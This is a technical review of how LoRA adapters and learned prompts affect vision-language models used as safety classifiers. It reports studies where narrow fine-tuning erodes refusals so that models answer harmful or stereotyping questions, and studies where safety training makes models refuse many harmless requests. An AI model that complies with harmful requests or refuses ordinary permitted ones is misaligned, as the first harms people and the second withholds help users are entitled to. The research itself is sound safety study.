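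Some of the errors may come from differing definitions of "hateful". An adapter trained on racist and sexist memes learns a definition that may not cover an insulting joke about a politician and a virus. The marketplace would have the same problem if its moderators had labelled nudity and firearms but never decided what to do about threats.

### Looking up labelled examples

Mei and colleagues propose a remedy that lets the system look up labelled memes when it is given a new kind of meme. They add a small network that turns the model's final internal vector into a new vector $g$ for comparing memes, and a logistic-regression head that takes $g$ as input. The first stage of training trains the adapter, the network and the head together. The second keeps the adapter fixed and continues training only the network and the head.

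For each training meme, the second stage finds a similar meme with the same label, $g^+$, and a similar one with the opposite label, $g^-$. It adds this loss to the head's ordinary classification loss, where $s$ is the cosine similarity:

$$L = -\ln\frac{e^{s(g,g^+)}}{e^{s(g,g^+)}+e^{s(g,g^-)}}$$

The loss falls as $g$ moves closer to the meme that shares its label and away from the other. To label a meme from a new dataset, the system finds its $K$ nearest neighbours among labelled memes from that dataset and lets them vote:

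$$p(\text{hateful}) = \sigma\!\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_k\, s(g_k,g)\right)$$

Here $y_k$ is 1 for a hateful neighbour and −1 for a benign one. For example, two hateful neighbours with similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 and a benign one with 0.7 give a sum of 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.7 = 1.0, which corresponds to a probability of 73%. Performance stopped improving at about 20 neighbours.

With Qwen2-VL-7B, accuracy was higher than with the ordinary adapter by 26.5 points on HarMeme and 13.7 on MAMI, but by only 0.7 on MultiOFF. These gains depend on having labelled examples from the new dataset. When the same trained model wrote its verdict without looking up examples, it scored 64.3% on HatefulMemes and 60.3% on HarMeme, compared with 63.2% and 64.1% for the base model. Putting four labelled memes in the prompt of an ordinary adapted model was not a reliable substitute for looking up examples. It raised accuracy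 by 7.2 points on HarMeme but lowered it by 9.1 on PrideMM.

The logistic-regression head did even worse, with 55.4% on HatefulMemes and 52.2% on HarMeme. On familiar memes, its accuracy was within 0.2 points of the written verdict's. An ordinary accuracy test would therefore show a developer almost no difference between the two, although they differ by about 8 points on unfamiliar content.

Much of the HarMeme gain doesn't need an adapter. When the researchers skipped the first stage and trained only the small network and head, leaving the VLM unchanged, the system reached 78.1% on HarMeme. On HatefulMemes it reached 62.1%, slightly below the base model, so the adapter mattered there. Like other separate heads, this version would suit the marketplace's shared model.

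The marketplace could add labelled photographs of threats to such a collection without retraining. But it would first have to notice that threats were appearing, so the method can't be relied on to catch the first one.

### LoRA against full fine-tuning on text prompts

LoRA itself may not be the cause of poor labels on unfamiliar content, and full fine-tuning may not do better. In October 2026, Alderete and colleagues compared the two methods on text-only prompts and kept nearly everything else the same.

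The researchers trained two language models of 400 million parameters. One is an encoder, in which every token attends to the whole prompt, and the other is a decoder, in which each token attends only to earlier ones, as in a chat model. The models had the same pretraining data, tokenizer, number of layers and vector width. The researchers trained both on 29,095 labelled prompts from Aegis 2.0, a safety dataset, for 1,818 steps in batches of 16. They used adapters of rank 16 on all attention and feed-forward matrices. They repeated most settings with 15 seeds.

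The deliberate exception was the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Following earlier work, the researchers gave LoRA a rate ten times that of full fine-tuning. At those rates, full fine-tuning led by 2.1 to 2.8 points when the models trained on labels alone. Much of LoRA's apparent weakness on the encoder came from training steps that were too large. A search over six rates found that the encoder's adapter did best at a quarter of its original rate. With both methods at their best rates, LoRA scored 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%, well within the 2 points that the researchers had decided beforehand to count as equivalent.

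They also tested the decoder with three task formats: a label from a classification head, a written verdict, and a written verdict followed by a one-sentence reason. A larger model, Ministral 3 8B Instruct, wrote the reasons for the training prompts. The table shows selected results at the original learning rates. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsafe prompts caught and the share of safe prompts passed.

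| Model and format | Familiar prompts | Real chat traffic | Artificial jailbreaks | Harmless lookalikes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder, verdict, LoRA | 78.7% | 76.8% | 55.7% | 66.0% |
| Decoder, verdict, full | 81.3% | 77.8% | 57.7% | 45.7% |
| Decoder, verdict and reason, LoRA | 82.7% | 84.5% | 69.0% | 29.1% |
| Decoder, verdict and reason, full | 82.6% | 86.3% | 68.7% | 34.2% |
| Encoder, head, LoRA | 82.6% | 79.1% | 63.8% | 37.9% |
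| Encoder, head, full | 84.6% | 82.4% | 69.6% | 27.1% |
| Ministral 8B, instruction only | 76.8% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.6% |

Switching between a classification head and a written verdict barely changed accuracy on familiar prompts. Training the model to write a reason after its verdict raised LoRA's accuracy by 4.0 points and closed its gap with full fine-tuning. Because the reason follows the verdict, it can help only by changing what the model learns in training, and a live system could stop generating after the first word.

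To test why training on reasons helped, the researchers replaced the reasons with other text. A fixed sentence of the same length gave no gain, so longer answers alone don't help. Reasons written for other prompts with the same label kept 60% of the gain, and reasons taken from other prompts regardless of label kept 42%. The model quickly learned the fixed sentence, while the borrowed reasons stayed unpredictable and kept contributing to the loss. The full gain of 4.0 points may overstate the benefit of training on reasons, because the verdict-only adapter scored 1.7 points higher when retrained at half its original learning rate, and the researchers didn't retune the adapter trained on reasons.

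On 10,165 real user prompts from ToxicChat, some trained models beat the prompted 8-billion-parameter model and others did worse. Only 7.3% of those prompts are toxic, so a classifier that labeled every prompt non-toxic would have 92.7% accuracy but 50% balanced accuracy. The trained models did worse than the 8-billion-parameter model on every artificial jailbreak comparison, though the decoders that wrote their verdicts were disadvantaged there because they processed only the first 128 tokens of each prompt.

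The largest differences came from OR-Bench, which includes harmless prompts that look harmful. The trained models flagged 27% to 66% of 15,000 such prompts. The 8-billion-parameter model flagged 2% to 3%, and still caught about 94% of the toxic prompts in the same collection. Even with their thresholds set to catch as many toxic prompts as the 8-billion-parameter model, the models with heads flagged 11 to 33 times as many harmless ones.

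These errors don't measure side effects as defined here, because the small encoder and decoder performed at chance before training, even on the familiar prompts, and so had little ability to lose. The larger model comes from a different family, and its pretraining data may have included the test prompts. The comparison still gives the marketplace a reason for caution, since its base model is large enough to label pictures without training. If that model flags 3% of toy guns with only a written instruction and 30% with the adapter, an improvement of a few points on ordinary uploads may not justify using the adapter.

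### What a model loses while learning something else

In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) studied forgetting by teaching VLMs five skills in turn: telling bird species apart, counting objects, answering questions about medical images, reading text in pictures and reading clocks. They checked other abilities with eight benchmarks covering charts, documents, diagrams, science questions and everyday scenes. The 107,910 training examples included none of these benchmarks.

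They trained the model's own weights instead of adding adapters, and compared the effects of training only some parts of the model. In the table, the gain is the improvement on each skill immediately after training on it, averaged across skills. The other columns show the change in the average score on the eight benchmarks after training on all five skills. All figures are in points.

| Part trained | Gain on new skills, LLaVA-OneVision | Other skills, LLaVA-OneVision | Other skills, LLaVA-NeXT | Other skills, Qwen2.5-VL |
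|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | +29.9 | −27.4 | −32.0 | −17.5 |
| Language model | +31.8 | −23.3 | −35.9 | −24.6 |
| Attention matrices | +24.9 | −0.6 | −7.7 | +0.6 |
| Feed-forward modules | +31.1 | −15.7 | −16.3 | −10.9 |
| Feed-forward, without the output matrix | +30.5 | −2.1 | −8.7 | −4.6 |

Training only the vision encoder of LLaVA-OneVision raised scores on the new skills by 9.6 points but lowered scores on the others by 10.8. Training the attention matrices produced most of the gain from training the whole language model, with a small fraction of the loss. LLaVA-NeXT lost more on the other skills than the other two models did, whichever part of its language model was trained.

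A feed-forward module has three matrices. Two detect features in a token's vector, and the third, the output matrix, writes the result back to the vector. Freezing the output matrix removed most of the forgetting on LLaVA-OneVision and hardly reduced learning. The number of trained weights doesn't explain this, because the other two matrices still hold about 3.8 billion of the feed-forward modules' 5.7 billion weights, compared with 0.8 billion in the attention matrices.

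It isn't clear how far this applies to adapters. Zhu and colleagues tested LoRA and report that it balanced learning and retention less well than their two best settings, and often learned less. But they attached it only to the feed-forward modules, where training the weights themselves caused heavy forgetting. An attention-only adapter might have done better.

### Shifted output habits

Performance on the eight benchmarks fell sharply after training on the counting task and mostly recovered after training on medical questions, although neither task resembles the benchmarks. The counting examples probably did not erase the knowledge, since training on medical questions would be unlikely to restore it.

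Zhu and colleagues suggest that training a model on one answer format makes it produce that format everywhere. The counting instructions allowed only an integer as the answer, so a model could lower its training loss partly by making numbers more likely in general. One model with trained feed-forward modules still recognised things in pictures, but it had started to give counts instead of captions, such as "There are 2 photos in the photo".

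To measure the habit, they asked each model to caption 100 pictures and recorded how likely it was to write a number at each position. With $C$ for a list of 38 number tokens, $T$ for the length of a caption and $p_j$ for the probabilities at position $j$, the score for one caption is

$$H = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\max_{v\in C}\,p_j(v)$$

They averaged $H$ over the pictures. This average rose sharply when they trained the feed-forward modules and stayed near the base model's level when they trained only attention. Across methods and training stages, higher averages went with lower scores on the eight benchmarks (absolute rank correlation of 0.84).

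The correlation alone is modest evidence of causation, because many things change together during training. The recovery after a different task makes the explanation more convincing, but it doesn't show that all the lost ability was only hidden. Training the whole language model of LLaVA-OneVision still left a loss of 23.3 points after five tasks.

A safety adapter permits only two words, an even narrower answer format than the counting task's. The marketplace can reuse the measure by replacing the number tokens with "safe", "unsafe" and their spelling variants, then asking both the original and adapted models to caption harmless pictures of lamps and chairs. A higher $H$ in the adapted model would be an early sign that the adapter is affecting its captions, even if none yet contains a verdict.

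### A lost skill or a changed answer format

Suppose the base model answers 80% of 400 questions about product photographs correctly, and the adapted model 50%. The adapted model may no longer be able to count screws, or it may count them and then write "safe". The following test separates the two. Both models go through every step, on all the questions and not just those with lost answers:

1. Let the models answer freely. Score the answers, then read the adapted model's errors and count how many are verdicts, fragments or otherwise in the wrong form.
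2. Repeat the questions with an explicit format, such as "Answer in one sentence and do not judge whether the picture is safe".
3. Supply the beginning of the answer, for instance "The number of screws is", and let the model continue. The model then can't open with a verdict.
4. Give a list of possible answers, such as "two", "three", "four" and "six", and compare the probabilities that the model assigns to them, ignoring everything else it might have written.

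Let $D_{\text{free}}$ be the base model's accuracy minus the adapted model's when both answer freely, and $D_{\text{led}}$ the same difference when the beginning is supplied. The share of the loss that comes from the format is roughly

$$1-\frac{D_{\text{led}}}{D_{\text{free}}}$$

If the base model scores 81% and the adapted model 77% with the supplied beginning, the difference shrinks from 30 points to 4, and about 87% of the loss was due to format. If they score 81% and 53%, the adapted model has mostly lost the skill, or at least can't use it while the adapter is attached. Measuring the 4-point difference precisely would still require a larger test, because if a tenth of the answers switched between right and wrong, the 95% confidence interval would be about 1 to 7 points.

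With four options in the step 4 list, a model that has completely lost the skill still gets about 25% by guessing, so the test understates the loss. The list can also make a base model look worse than it is. Ashkboos, Desai and Ghita (2026), in *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation*, scored a text model, Qwen3-8B, in both ways on sorting financial headlines into 35 types of event. The base model wrote the correct type for 77.3% of the headlines but ranked it first for only 52.6%. With one of their adapters, the model wrote the correct type for 80.7% and ranked it first for 84.4%.

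Training therefore improved the same model by 3.4 points on one measure and by 31.8 on the other. Most of the larger gain probably came from the model learning to begin its answer with the name of a type, since the base model could already write most of the correct names. A developer who compared a base model's written answers with an adapted model's ranked options would confuse differences in answer format with differences in skill.

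A customer who asks how many screws there are and gets "safe" has no useful answer, even if the model can still count. But knowing whether it can helps the developer choose a fix. Varied answer formats in training might break a habit of answering "safe", while a model that can no longer count probably needs weaker training or examples of counting.

### Rank, training steps and supervision

In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (January 2024), Kalajdzievski proposed a formula for how forgetting grows as a LoRA adapter trains. He added adapters of rank 8 to 256 to all attention and feed-forward matrices of Llama 2 7B chat, a text model. He trained each one for 260 steps, either on OpenOrca, a set of instructions with answers, or on recent news articles.

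His measure of forgetting doesn't depend on correct answers. For each position $x$ in a collection of Wikipedia text, the base model predicts a next token $\hat y_x$, and the measure asks how improbable the adapted model finds it:

$$L_f = -\operatorname{mean}_x\,\ln p'(\hat y_x \mid x)$$

It starts above zero even without training, because the base model isn't certain of its own predictions. Kalajdzievski found that forgetting rose almost in a straight line as the loss on the training task, $L_{\text{ft}}$, fell:

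$$L_f \approx s - c\,L_{\text{ft}}$$

The constant $c$ was 1.73 for OpenOrca and 1.06 for the news articles. Lowering the training loss by 0.1 therefore raised forgetting by about 0.17 or 0.11, with little dependence on rank. The straight line explained 95% and 97% of the variation. He also fitted the training loss to the number of trained parameters $P$ and steps $N$:

$$L_{\text{ft}} = k\left[\left(\frac{a}{P}\right)^{\alpha}+\left(\frac{b}{N}\right)^{\beta}\right]^{\rho}+s_0$$

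All the constants are positive, so adding parameters or steps lowers the loss, but by less and less. Together, the two equations imply that higher rank and longer training increase forgetting because they fit the new task better. Kalajdzievski concluded that a developer can't avoid forgetting by stopping early or choosing a smaller adapter without losing performance on the new task.

Later results make that trade-off look less strict. In the object-detection study described earlier, adapters of rank 128 caused more forgetting than those of rank 64 without improving detection. This doesn't directly contradict the formula, which concerns training loss, not test accuracy. But developers care about test accuracy, and they may be able to lower the rank without reducing it.

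The number of training steps alone doesn't predict the loss of other skills either. Ashkboos and colleagues trained rank-32 adapters on 200,000 headlines for 781 steps, three times as many as Kalajdzievski, and with far larger batches. The training targets were only labels, as they would be for a safety classifier. In five groups of settings, scores on all three tests of general ability stayed the same or rose slightly. MMLU-Pro scores were 62.5% to 62.8%, compared with 62.2% for the base model, and IFEval scores were 84.3% to 84.8%, compared with 84.3%.

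The researchers had picked these five from 432 training runs because they beat the base model on every task, including the tests of general ability. The five runs show that training on labels alone need not damage other skills, but because they were chosen for their good results, they can't be used to estimate how often it does. Four of the five used the lower learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, which makes each training step smaller, and four used a LoRA scaling constant of 8, which also keeps the adapter's changes small. Alderete and colleagues found that smaller steps improved labelling accuracy too, so the marketplace has little reason to start with large ones.

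Adding reasoning to the training targets had different effects in the two studies. In the headline study, adapters trained on a larger model's reasoning followed by the label ranked the correct label first less often than adapters trained on labels alone. Their MMLU-Pro scores sometimes rose slightly, to 63.9% at most, and their scores on the other two tests stayed within ordinary variation. In the prompt-safety study, adding a one-sentence reason after the verdict improved the labels. The order may explain the difference, because reasoning changes the context in which the model learns the label only when it comes first. Alderete and colleagues didn't test other skills, so the benefit of putting a reason after the verdict was shown only for labelling.

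A model's benchmark score can also stay nearly the same while many of its answers change. In one of Kalajdzievski's tests, 200 training steps on OpenOrca lowered accuracy on the harder multiple-choice questions in ARC only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the adapted model gave the same answer as the base model just 67.2% of the time. Ashkboos and colleagues report only average scores, so their adapters may also have changed many answers.

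## Adapters and the model's own refusals

An adapter can also make the model refuse too few requests or too many. Researchers have seen both effects, sometimes after a single training run. The outcome depends on the training examples, what the model learns to write, and how strongly the training changes it.

### Refusing harmless requests after safety training

Shayegani and colleagues found that VLMs often comply when a harmful request asks for a point or a box. They also trained two of the models to refuse such requests. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 120 harmful requests with refusals as targets, 1,400 harmless requests close to sensitive subjects, and 1,548 ordinary pointing exercises.

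The trained model refused 96.5% of harmful pointing requests from VLSU, up from 9.7%, and its pointing ability barely changed (65.4% on PointArena, compared with 65.5%). It refused only 1.3% to 3.7% of harmless requests built like the training data. But on MOSSBench, which has harmless requests that look harmful and was not used in training, refusals rose from 15.3% to 24.7%, or from 46 to 74 of the 300 requests. This rise is unlikely to be due to chance, because McNemar's test would give 28²/120 = 6.5, above the threshold of 3.84, even if the model had refused entirely different requests before and after training.

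MOSSBench also has harmful counterparts to its harmless requests, and the model's refusal rate on these rose from 73.8% to 85.2%. The gap between the harmful and harmless refusal rates was 58.5 points before training and 60.5 points after. On this benchmark, the model refused more requests of both kinds but became hardly any better at telling them apart.

For comparison, Shayegani and colleagues cite much larger increases from an earlier paper, and those figures appear in that paper's results. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGRPO*, trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking with two existing methods. VLGuard fine-tunes a model on curated pictures and instructions about safety, and Think-in-Safety adds written reasoning about risks. Their own method, SafeGRPO, uses reinforcement learning. The model writes its reasoning, labels the picture, the text and the combination as safe or unsafe, and then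 answers or refuses. Fixed rules reward correct labels and the correct choice between answering and refusing.

| Model | Training | Harmless MOSSBench requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | none | 21.0% |
| | VLGuard | 95.0% |
| | Think-in-Safety | 64.0% |
| | SafeGRPO | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | none | 15.3% |
| | full mixture of Shayegani and colleagues | 24.7% |
| | same, without harmless safety examples | 91.3% |
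| | same, without safety examples in question form | 55.0% |
| | same, without safety examples in pointing form | 27.3% |

The two halves of the table aren't strictly comparable because both the base models and the language models that judged the refusals differ. Still, the SafeGRPO result shows that safety training doesn't have to increase over-refusal.

VLGuard training also lowered the model's average on five general benchmarks from 78.0% to 16.9%. On POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about what is in a picture, its score fell from 87.4% to 19.2%. Even a model that couldn't recognise objects would score about 50% by guessing, so this one must often have failed to give a usable answer. Rong and colleagues attribute the declines to a departure from the required answer format and overfitting to the safety data.

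As far as the papers describe the training, these increases in over-refusal came from training the language model itself rather than an adapter. Rong and colleagues trained all of the language model's weights for VLGuard and Think-in-Safety. Shayegani and colleagues also trained the language model and mention no adapter. A LoRA adapter might increase over-refusal less, but one comparison gives reason to doubt it. When Alderete and colleagues compared small text classifiers, LoRA flagged more harmless inputs that resemble harmful ones than full fine-tuning did in two of three set-ups.

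### How the training examples steer refusals

Shayegani and colleagues retrained Qwen3-VL-8B several times, leaving out one kind of example each time. When they left out the 1,400 harmless requests, the model refused 91.3% of MOSSBench and every harmless pointing request in their social bias test. It still scored 65.1% on PointArena, so a test of ordinary pointing would not have revealed the problem.

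The harmless examples also had to take the same form as the requests the model would later receive. When the researchers removed all the safety examples posed as questions and kept those that asked for a point or box, the model refused at most 4.3% of harmless pointing requests but 55.0% of the questions in MOSSBench.

The opposite experiment removed the safety examples that asked for a point or box, leaving 20 refusals in the data, all in reply to questions. Refusals of harmful VLSU questions rose from 78.0% to 86.5%, but refusals of the matching pointing requests fell from 9.7% to 1.8%. On the social-bias test, pointing refusals fell from 15.0% to zero. A likely reason for the drop in pointing refusals is that the data still included the 1,548 pointing exercises, and the model learned to answer every one of them.

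The marketplace's 3,000 uploads have a similar imbalance, because none of them shows the model a request that it should decline.

Refusal counts can be misleading. In another of these runs, the researchers removed every example with coordinates as the answer, and the model then appeared to refuse 100% of harmful VLSU pointing requests. But it also failed to point at anything harmless, and it scored 6.7% on PointArena. The judge had counted empty answers as refusals, so the model looked perfectly safe because it had lost the ability to point.

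### An adapter trained on racist answers

In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) used LoRA to train a model to write harmful answers. The training examples paired photographs of faces with questions that invite racial stereotypes, such as whether a teenager is already involved in crime. The target answers accepted the stereotype and elaborated on it.

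They trained Gemma3-4B on 1,500 of these examples in a single pass, with adapters of rank 8 to 256 on the vision and language layers. They then gave it two tests of ordinary questions on other subjects, one with 150 text-only questions and the other with 250 questions about everyday photographs. The model answered each question three times, another model rated the answers for harmfulness from 0 to 100, and the worst rating counted.

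| LoRA rank | Questions with pictures | Text-only questions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 39.12 | 1.19 |
| 128 | 70.71 | 41.19 |

On the questions with pictures, the base model scored 1.37. With the rank-256 adapter it scored 71.38, only slightly higher than with the rank-128 adapter. A developer who tested the rank-8 adapter on text alone would have seen almost nothing wrong with it.

The rank-8 figure needs some caution because Gulati and Raval give the same score and margin of error, 39.12 ± 1.51, for a different experiment in which only 10% of the training data was harmful. Two separate runs are unlikely to match so closely, so one of the figures may be a copying error. The main finding doesn't depend on the rank-8 figure, because the text-only score at rank 128 is also 29.5 points below the score with pictures.

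Rank itself may not have caused the increase. The researchers kept the scaling factor $s$ at 1 and used the same learning rate at every rank. A higher-rank adapter sums more trained terms in $BA$, so with these settings it can also change the weights more in each step. A rank-8 adapter trained with larger steps might have shown the same increase.

The two tests also don't isolate the effect of having a picture, because they use different questions. Everyday photographs often show people, who may prompt the stereotypes that the adapter learned. The training examples also always included a picture, so a question with one resembles them more closely. Under either explanation, the marketplace's harmful test requests need pictures, because its adapter will learn from pictures. The best design gives the model each request four times: in text alone, with a blank picture, with a harmless photograph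 and with a photograph of what the request is about. Because the wording stays the same, the developer can see which part of the input weakens the refusal.

Further training only partly repaired the model. Training on about 2,000 harmless examples from an unrelated subject lowered the rank-128 score from 70.71 to 40.79. Subtracting the average difference between the two models' internal vectors while the model answered lowered the score from 70.71 to 50.36 at best.

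The study measures harmful answers to ordinary questions, not willingness to help with harmful requests. It also trained the model on the same kind of answer it later counted as a failure. A safety adapter is trained on harmful pictures but doesn't learn to write harmful answers, so a score near 70 would poorly predict its effect.

### Harmless training can weaken refusals too

Training on harmless data can also make models refuse fewer harmful requests. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) trained LoRA adapters for text-only chat models on school maths, medical exam questions or general instructions, and tested the adapted models on three sets of harmful requests. The table gives the range across those sets.

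| Model and training data | Harmful requests answered, LoRA | Harmful requests answered, RefusalGuard | Accuracy on the new task, LoRA and RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, maths | 39–46% | 5–7% | 78.0% and 74.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 34–39% | 3.5–5% | 81.0% and 79.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | 33–38% | 4–5.2% | 79.2% and 77.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instructions | 34.5–39.5% | 4.8–5.5% | 82.7% and 80.4% |

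These results don't include the models before training. Elsewhere, Asif and Amiri give a starting compliance rate of 7% for the Llama model, which suggests that harmless training raised compliance by about 30 points. Training on ten harmful examples raised it to between 69% and 75%. The exact figures are uncertain because the tables don't report variation between runs, but the loss of refusals appears with all three kinds of harmless data. It also fits Hunter and colleagues' finding that arbitrary fine-tuning can undo part of a model's chat training.

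RefusalGuard keeps the base model frozen and trains small edits to its internal vectors instead of a LoRA adapter. Before training, the researchers find a few directions in the base model's vectors that are linked to refusal. The method then penalises any edit that moves a vector along them. Let $h$ be a vector before an edit and $\tilde h$ the same vector after it, and let the columns of $R$ be the refusal directions, perpendicular to each other and of length one. The loss is

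$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \gamma\,\operatorname{mean}\left\lVert RR^\top(\tilde h-h)\right\rVert^2$$

The matrix $RR^\top$ keeps only the part of the edit that lies along the refusal directions. The penalty is zero if the edit has no such part, so the model can still learn the task through the other directions. The number $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty accounts for most of the reduction in compliance with harmful requests, rather than the switch from LoRA to edited vectors. With no penalty ($\gamma = 0$), the Llama model complied with 41% of harmful requests. It complied with 12% at $\gamma = 0.1$ and 7%, its starting rate, at $\gamma = 0.5$. Its score on ordinary tasks fell from 78.1% with no penalty to 77.2% at 0.1 and 74.9% at 0.5.

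A developer could apply the same penalty to a LoRA adapter by comparing the model's vectors with the adapter attached and detached. It might work less well for a safety classifier, for two reasons. The penalty covers only the training inputs, which are uploads, so it protects the model's response to a customer's question about cleaning products only if the effect carries over to such questions. The directions linked to refusal also probably overlap with those that represent harm, which the adapter needs for its labels. Blocking changes along these directions could make the classifier less accurate, although a base model that already recognises most harm may not need to change much along them.

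### Would training on labels do the same?

The models in these studies mostly learned to write refusals, harmful answers or ordinary answers. The marketplace's adapter learns to write "safe" or "unsafe", and there are reasons to expect that it could make the model refuse more often, less often or about as often as before.

It could weaken refusals through the training loss itself. With cross-entropy over all possible tokens, the gradient for token $a$, whose raw score is $z_a$ and whose probability is $p(a)$, is

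$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_a} = p(a)-\mathbf{1}[a=\text{correct label}]$$

Training the adapter raises the score of the correct label and lowers every other token's score in proportion to its probability. Suppose the base model would begin its reply with "Sorry" 30% of the time for a picture of gore and 0.1% of the time for a picture of a chair. Training would then push "Sorry" down 300 times as strongly for the gore. The adapter would learn to suppress refusals on the same pictures that the base model tends to refuse.

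That pressure may be very small in practice, because the model is instructed only to give a verdict and the base model may almost never refuse to give one. The developer can check this before training by measuring the probability of a refusal on each of the 3,000 uploads. The developer can also calculate the loss from the scores of the two labels alone, which removes the direct push on all other tokens. Refusals could still change, because the same adapter affects every token's score.

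Label training could instead cause over-refusal. Shayegani and colleagues measured how far the model's vectors lay along a line from harmless requests (0) to harmful ones (1). In Qwen3-VL-8B, their training moved the average for harmful pointing requests from 0.23 to 0.56, and for harmless ones from 0.15 to 0.25. If learning to label uploads also moves dangerous-looking things towards the harmful end, the model could become more likely to refuse a customer's question about a kitchen knife. The effect can also spread from one kind of request to another. The training for one version of their model included refusals of pointing requests but none of harmful questions, yet that version refused 86.8% of VLSU questions, up from 78.0%.

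But recognising harm doesn't always lead to refusal. VisionReasoner-7B writes out its reasoning before it answers. On harmful pointing requests in the social-bias test, that reasoning favoured refusal 64.5% of the time, but the model still marked a person in over 99% of cases. Similarly, the Llama model that Asif and Amiri trained on maths scored at least 0.93 out of 1 for recognising harmful requests but still answered more than a third of them. An adapter could improve recognition of harm while refusals stay the same or decline.

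The screening instruction may also limit the adapter's effect on refusals. The instruction appears in every training example but never in a customer's question, so the adapter might learn behavior that depends on it. Training on pointing exercises changed refusals of pointing requests much more than refusals of questions, which mildly supports this idea.

The closest case among these studies is a version of SafeGRPO that Rong and colleagues rewarded only for correct safety labels. It scored lower on safety tests than the version rewarded for both labels and behaviour, which suggests that labels alone don't teach a model everything it needs to refuse well. However, Rong and colleagues instructed this model to refuse whenever it had labelled the combination unsafe, a link between label and refusal that the marketplace's training would not create. Safety scores also don't measure whether the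 model refused more harmless requests.

### An experiment that would tell

A direct test would extend the indoor-or-outdoor control described earlier by training several adapters on the same 3,000 uploads, with the same settings but different targets. Qwen3-VL-8B is a convenient base model because its refusal rates on VLSU and MOSSBench are known. Each adapter would need to be trained with at least three seeds.

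| Adapter | Target for an unsafe upload | Target for a safe upload |
|---|---|---|
| Safety labels | "unsafe" | "safe" |
| Coded safety labels | "B" | "A" |
| Unrelated labels | "indoors" or "outdoors" | "indoors" or "outdoors" |
| Refusals | a short refusal | the base model's own description |

The model would answer harmful and harmless requests in customers' words, with each adapter still attached but without the screening instruction. The harmful requests would come in the four versions described above and also ask for a point or box. The harmless ones would include MOSSBench and requests about the marketplace's own photographs of toy guns and knives.

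If the two adapters trained on safety labels weaken refusals and the one trained on unrelated labels doesn't, learning to judge harm causes the weakening. A difference between the two safety adapters would come from the words "safe" and "unsafe". The refusal adapter is trained on the same pictures to change refusals, so it shows how large a change those pictures can produce.

The judge must sort the replies into answers, refusals and bare labels. An adapted model might reply "unsafe" to a request for poisonous gas. That gives the customer nothing dangerous, but it isn't the base model's refusal, and counting it as one would make a model that labels everything seem very safe. If the model replies "unsafe" to a question about sharpening a kitchen knife, it has in effect refused the customer.

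The existing test sets are large enough to detect effects as large as those in these studies. If a tenth of the replies switch between refusing and answering, there is an 80% chance of detecting a net change of about 3.4 points with the 659 harmful VLSU requests, or about 5 points with the 300 harmless MOSSBench requests. An increase like the 9.4 points that Shayegani and colleagues found would be easy to detect, but detecting a 2-point change would probably take more requests.

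The experiment should also compare two adapter ranks, for instance 8 and 128. The first comparison would use the same learning rate for both, as Gulati and Raval did. The second would adjust the learning rate until both adapters label held-out uploads equally well. If the higher rank changes refusals more only in the first comparison, the difference comes from the strength of the training rather than the rank.

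## Reducing side effects during training

Training choices matter most when the learned prompt or adapter has to stay attached, and much less when a router attaches it only by mistake. Suppose better training raised accuracy with the prompt attached from 50% to 75%. This would raise overall accuracy by 25 points if the prompt were always on, but by only 0.5 points in the earlier example, where the router errs on 2% of questions.

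### Keeping CLIP's text vectors close to the originals

Yao, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Visual-Language Prompt Tuning with Knowledge-guided Context Optimization*, noticed that CoOp lost more accuracy on untrained classes when training had moved its text vectors further from those of the hand-written prompts. The texture dataset had both the largest movement and the largest relative loss, 20.6%. Their method, KgCoOp, adds the average squared distance to the cross-entropy loss:

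$$L = L_{\text{ce}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\lVert t_c - t_c^{0}\rVert^2$$

Here $t_c$ is the learned text vector for class $c$, $t_c^0$ is the vector from the hand-written prompt, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The developer computes each $t_c^0$ once, so training takes about as long as with CoOp.

ProGrad edits the training steps instead of adding a penalty. Zhu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-aligned Gradient for Prompt Tuning*, calculate two gradients for each batch. One, $g_{\text{task}}$, comes from the loss on the labels. The other, $g_{\text{base}}$, comes from the KL divergence between the base model's predictions and the prompted model's. Training then uses

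$$g = \begin{cases} g_{\text{task}} & \text{if } g_{\text{task}}\cdot g_{\text{base}} \ge 0\\[4pt] g_{\text{task}} - \dfrac{g_{\text{task}}\cdot g_{\text{base}}}{\lVert g_{\text{base}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{base}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the task gradient is (3, −2) and the base gradient is (0, 1). Their dot product is −2, so a step that improves the fit to the labels would also move the predictions away from CLIP's. ProGrad removes only the conflicting part of the task gradient, leaving (3, 0).

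Both methods date from the early work on learned prompts. *Learning Generalizable Prompt for CLIP with Class Similarity Knowledge* (Jung and Lee, 2025) proposes Similarity Alignment Regularization (SAR), which loses less accuracy on trained classes than KgCoOp does. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, over the usual 11 datasets. The 2023 figures come from Yao and colleagues, and the 2025 figures come from Jung and Lee, who retrained CoOp.

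| Method | Trained classes | Untrained classes |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP with hand-written prompts | 69.34 | 74.22 |
| CoOp, 2023 | 82.63 | 67.99 |
| ProGrad, 2023 | 82.48 | 70.75 |
| KgCoOp, 2023 | 80.73 | 73.6 |
| CoOp, 2025 | 82.35 | 66.61 |
| CoOp with the SAR loss, 2025 | 82.46 | 71.91 |
| CoOp with all parts of SAR, 2025 | 82.79 | 73.75 |

KgCoOp recovered most of the loss on untrained classes but dropped 1.9 points on trained ones. ProGrad recovered less, with almost no drop on trained classes. Staying close to CLIP also preserves CLIP's mistakes. Zhu and colleagues found that CLIP had also misclassified a large share of the pictures that ProGrad got wrong and CoOp got right.

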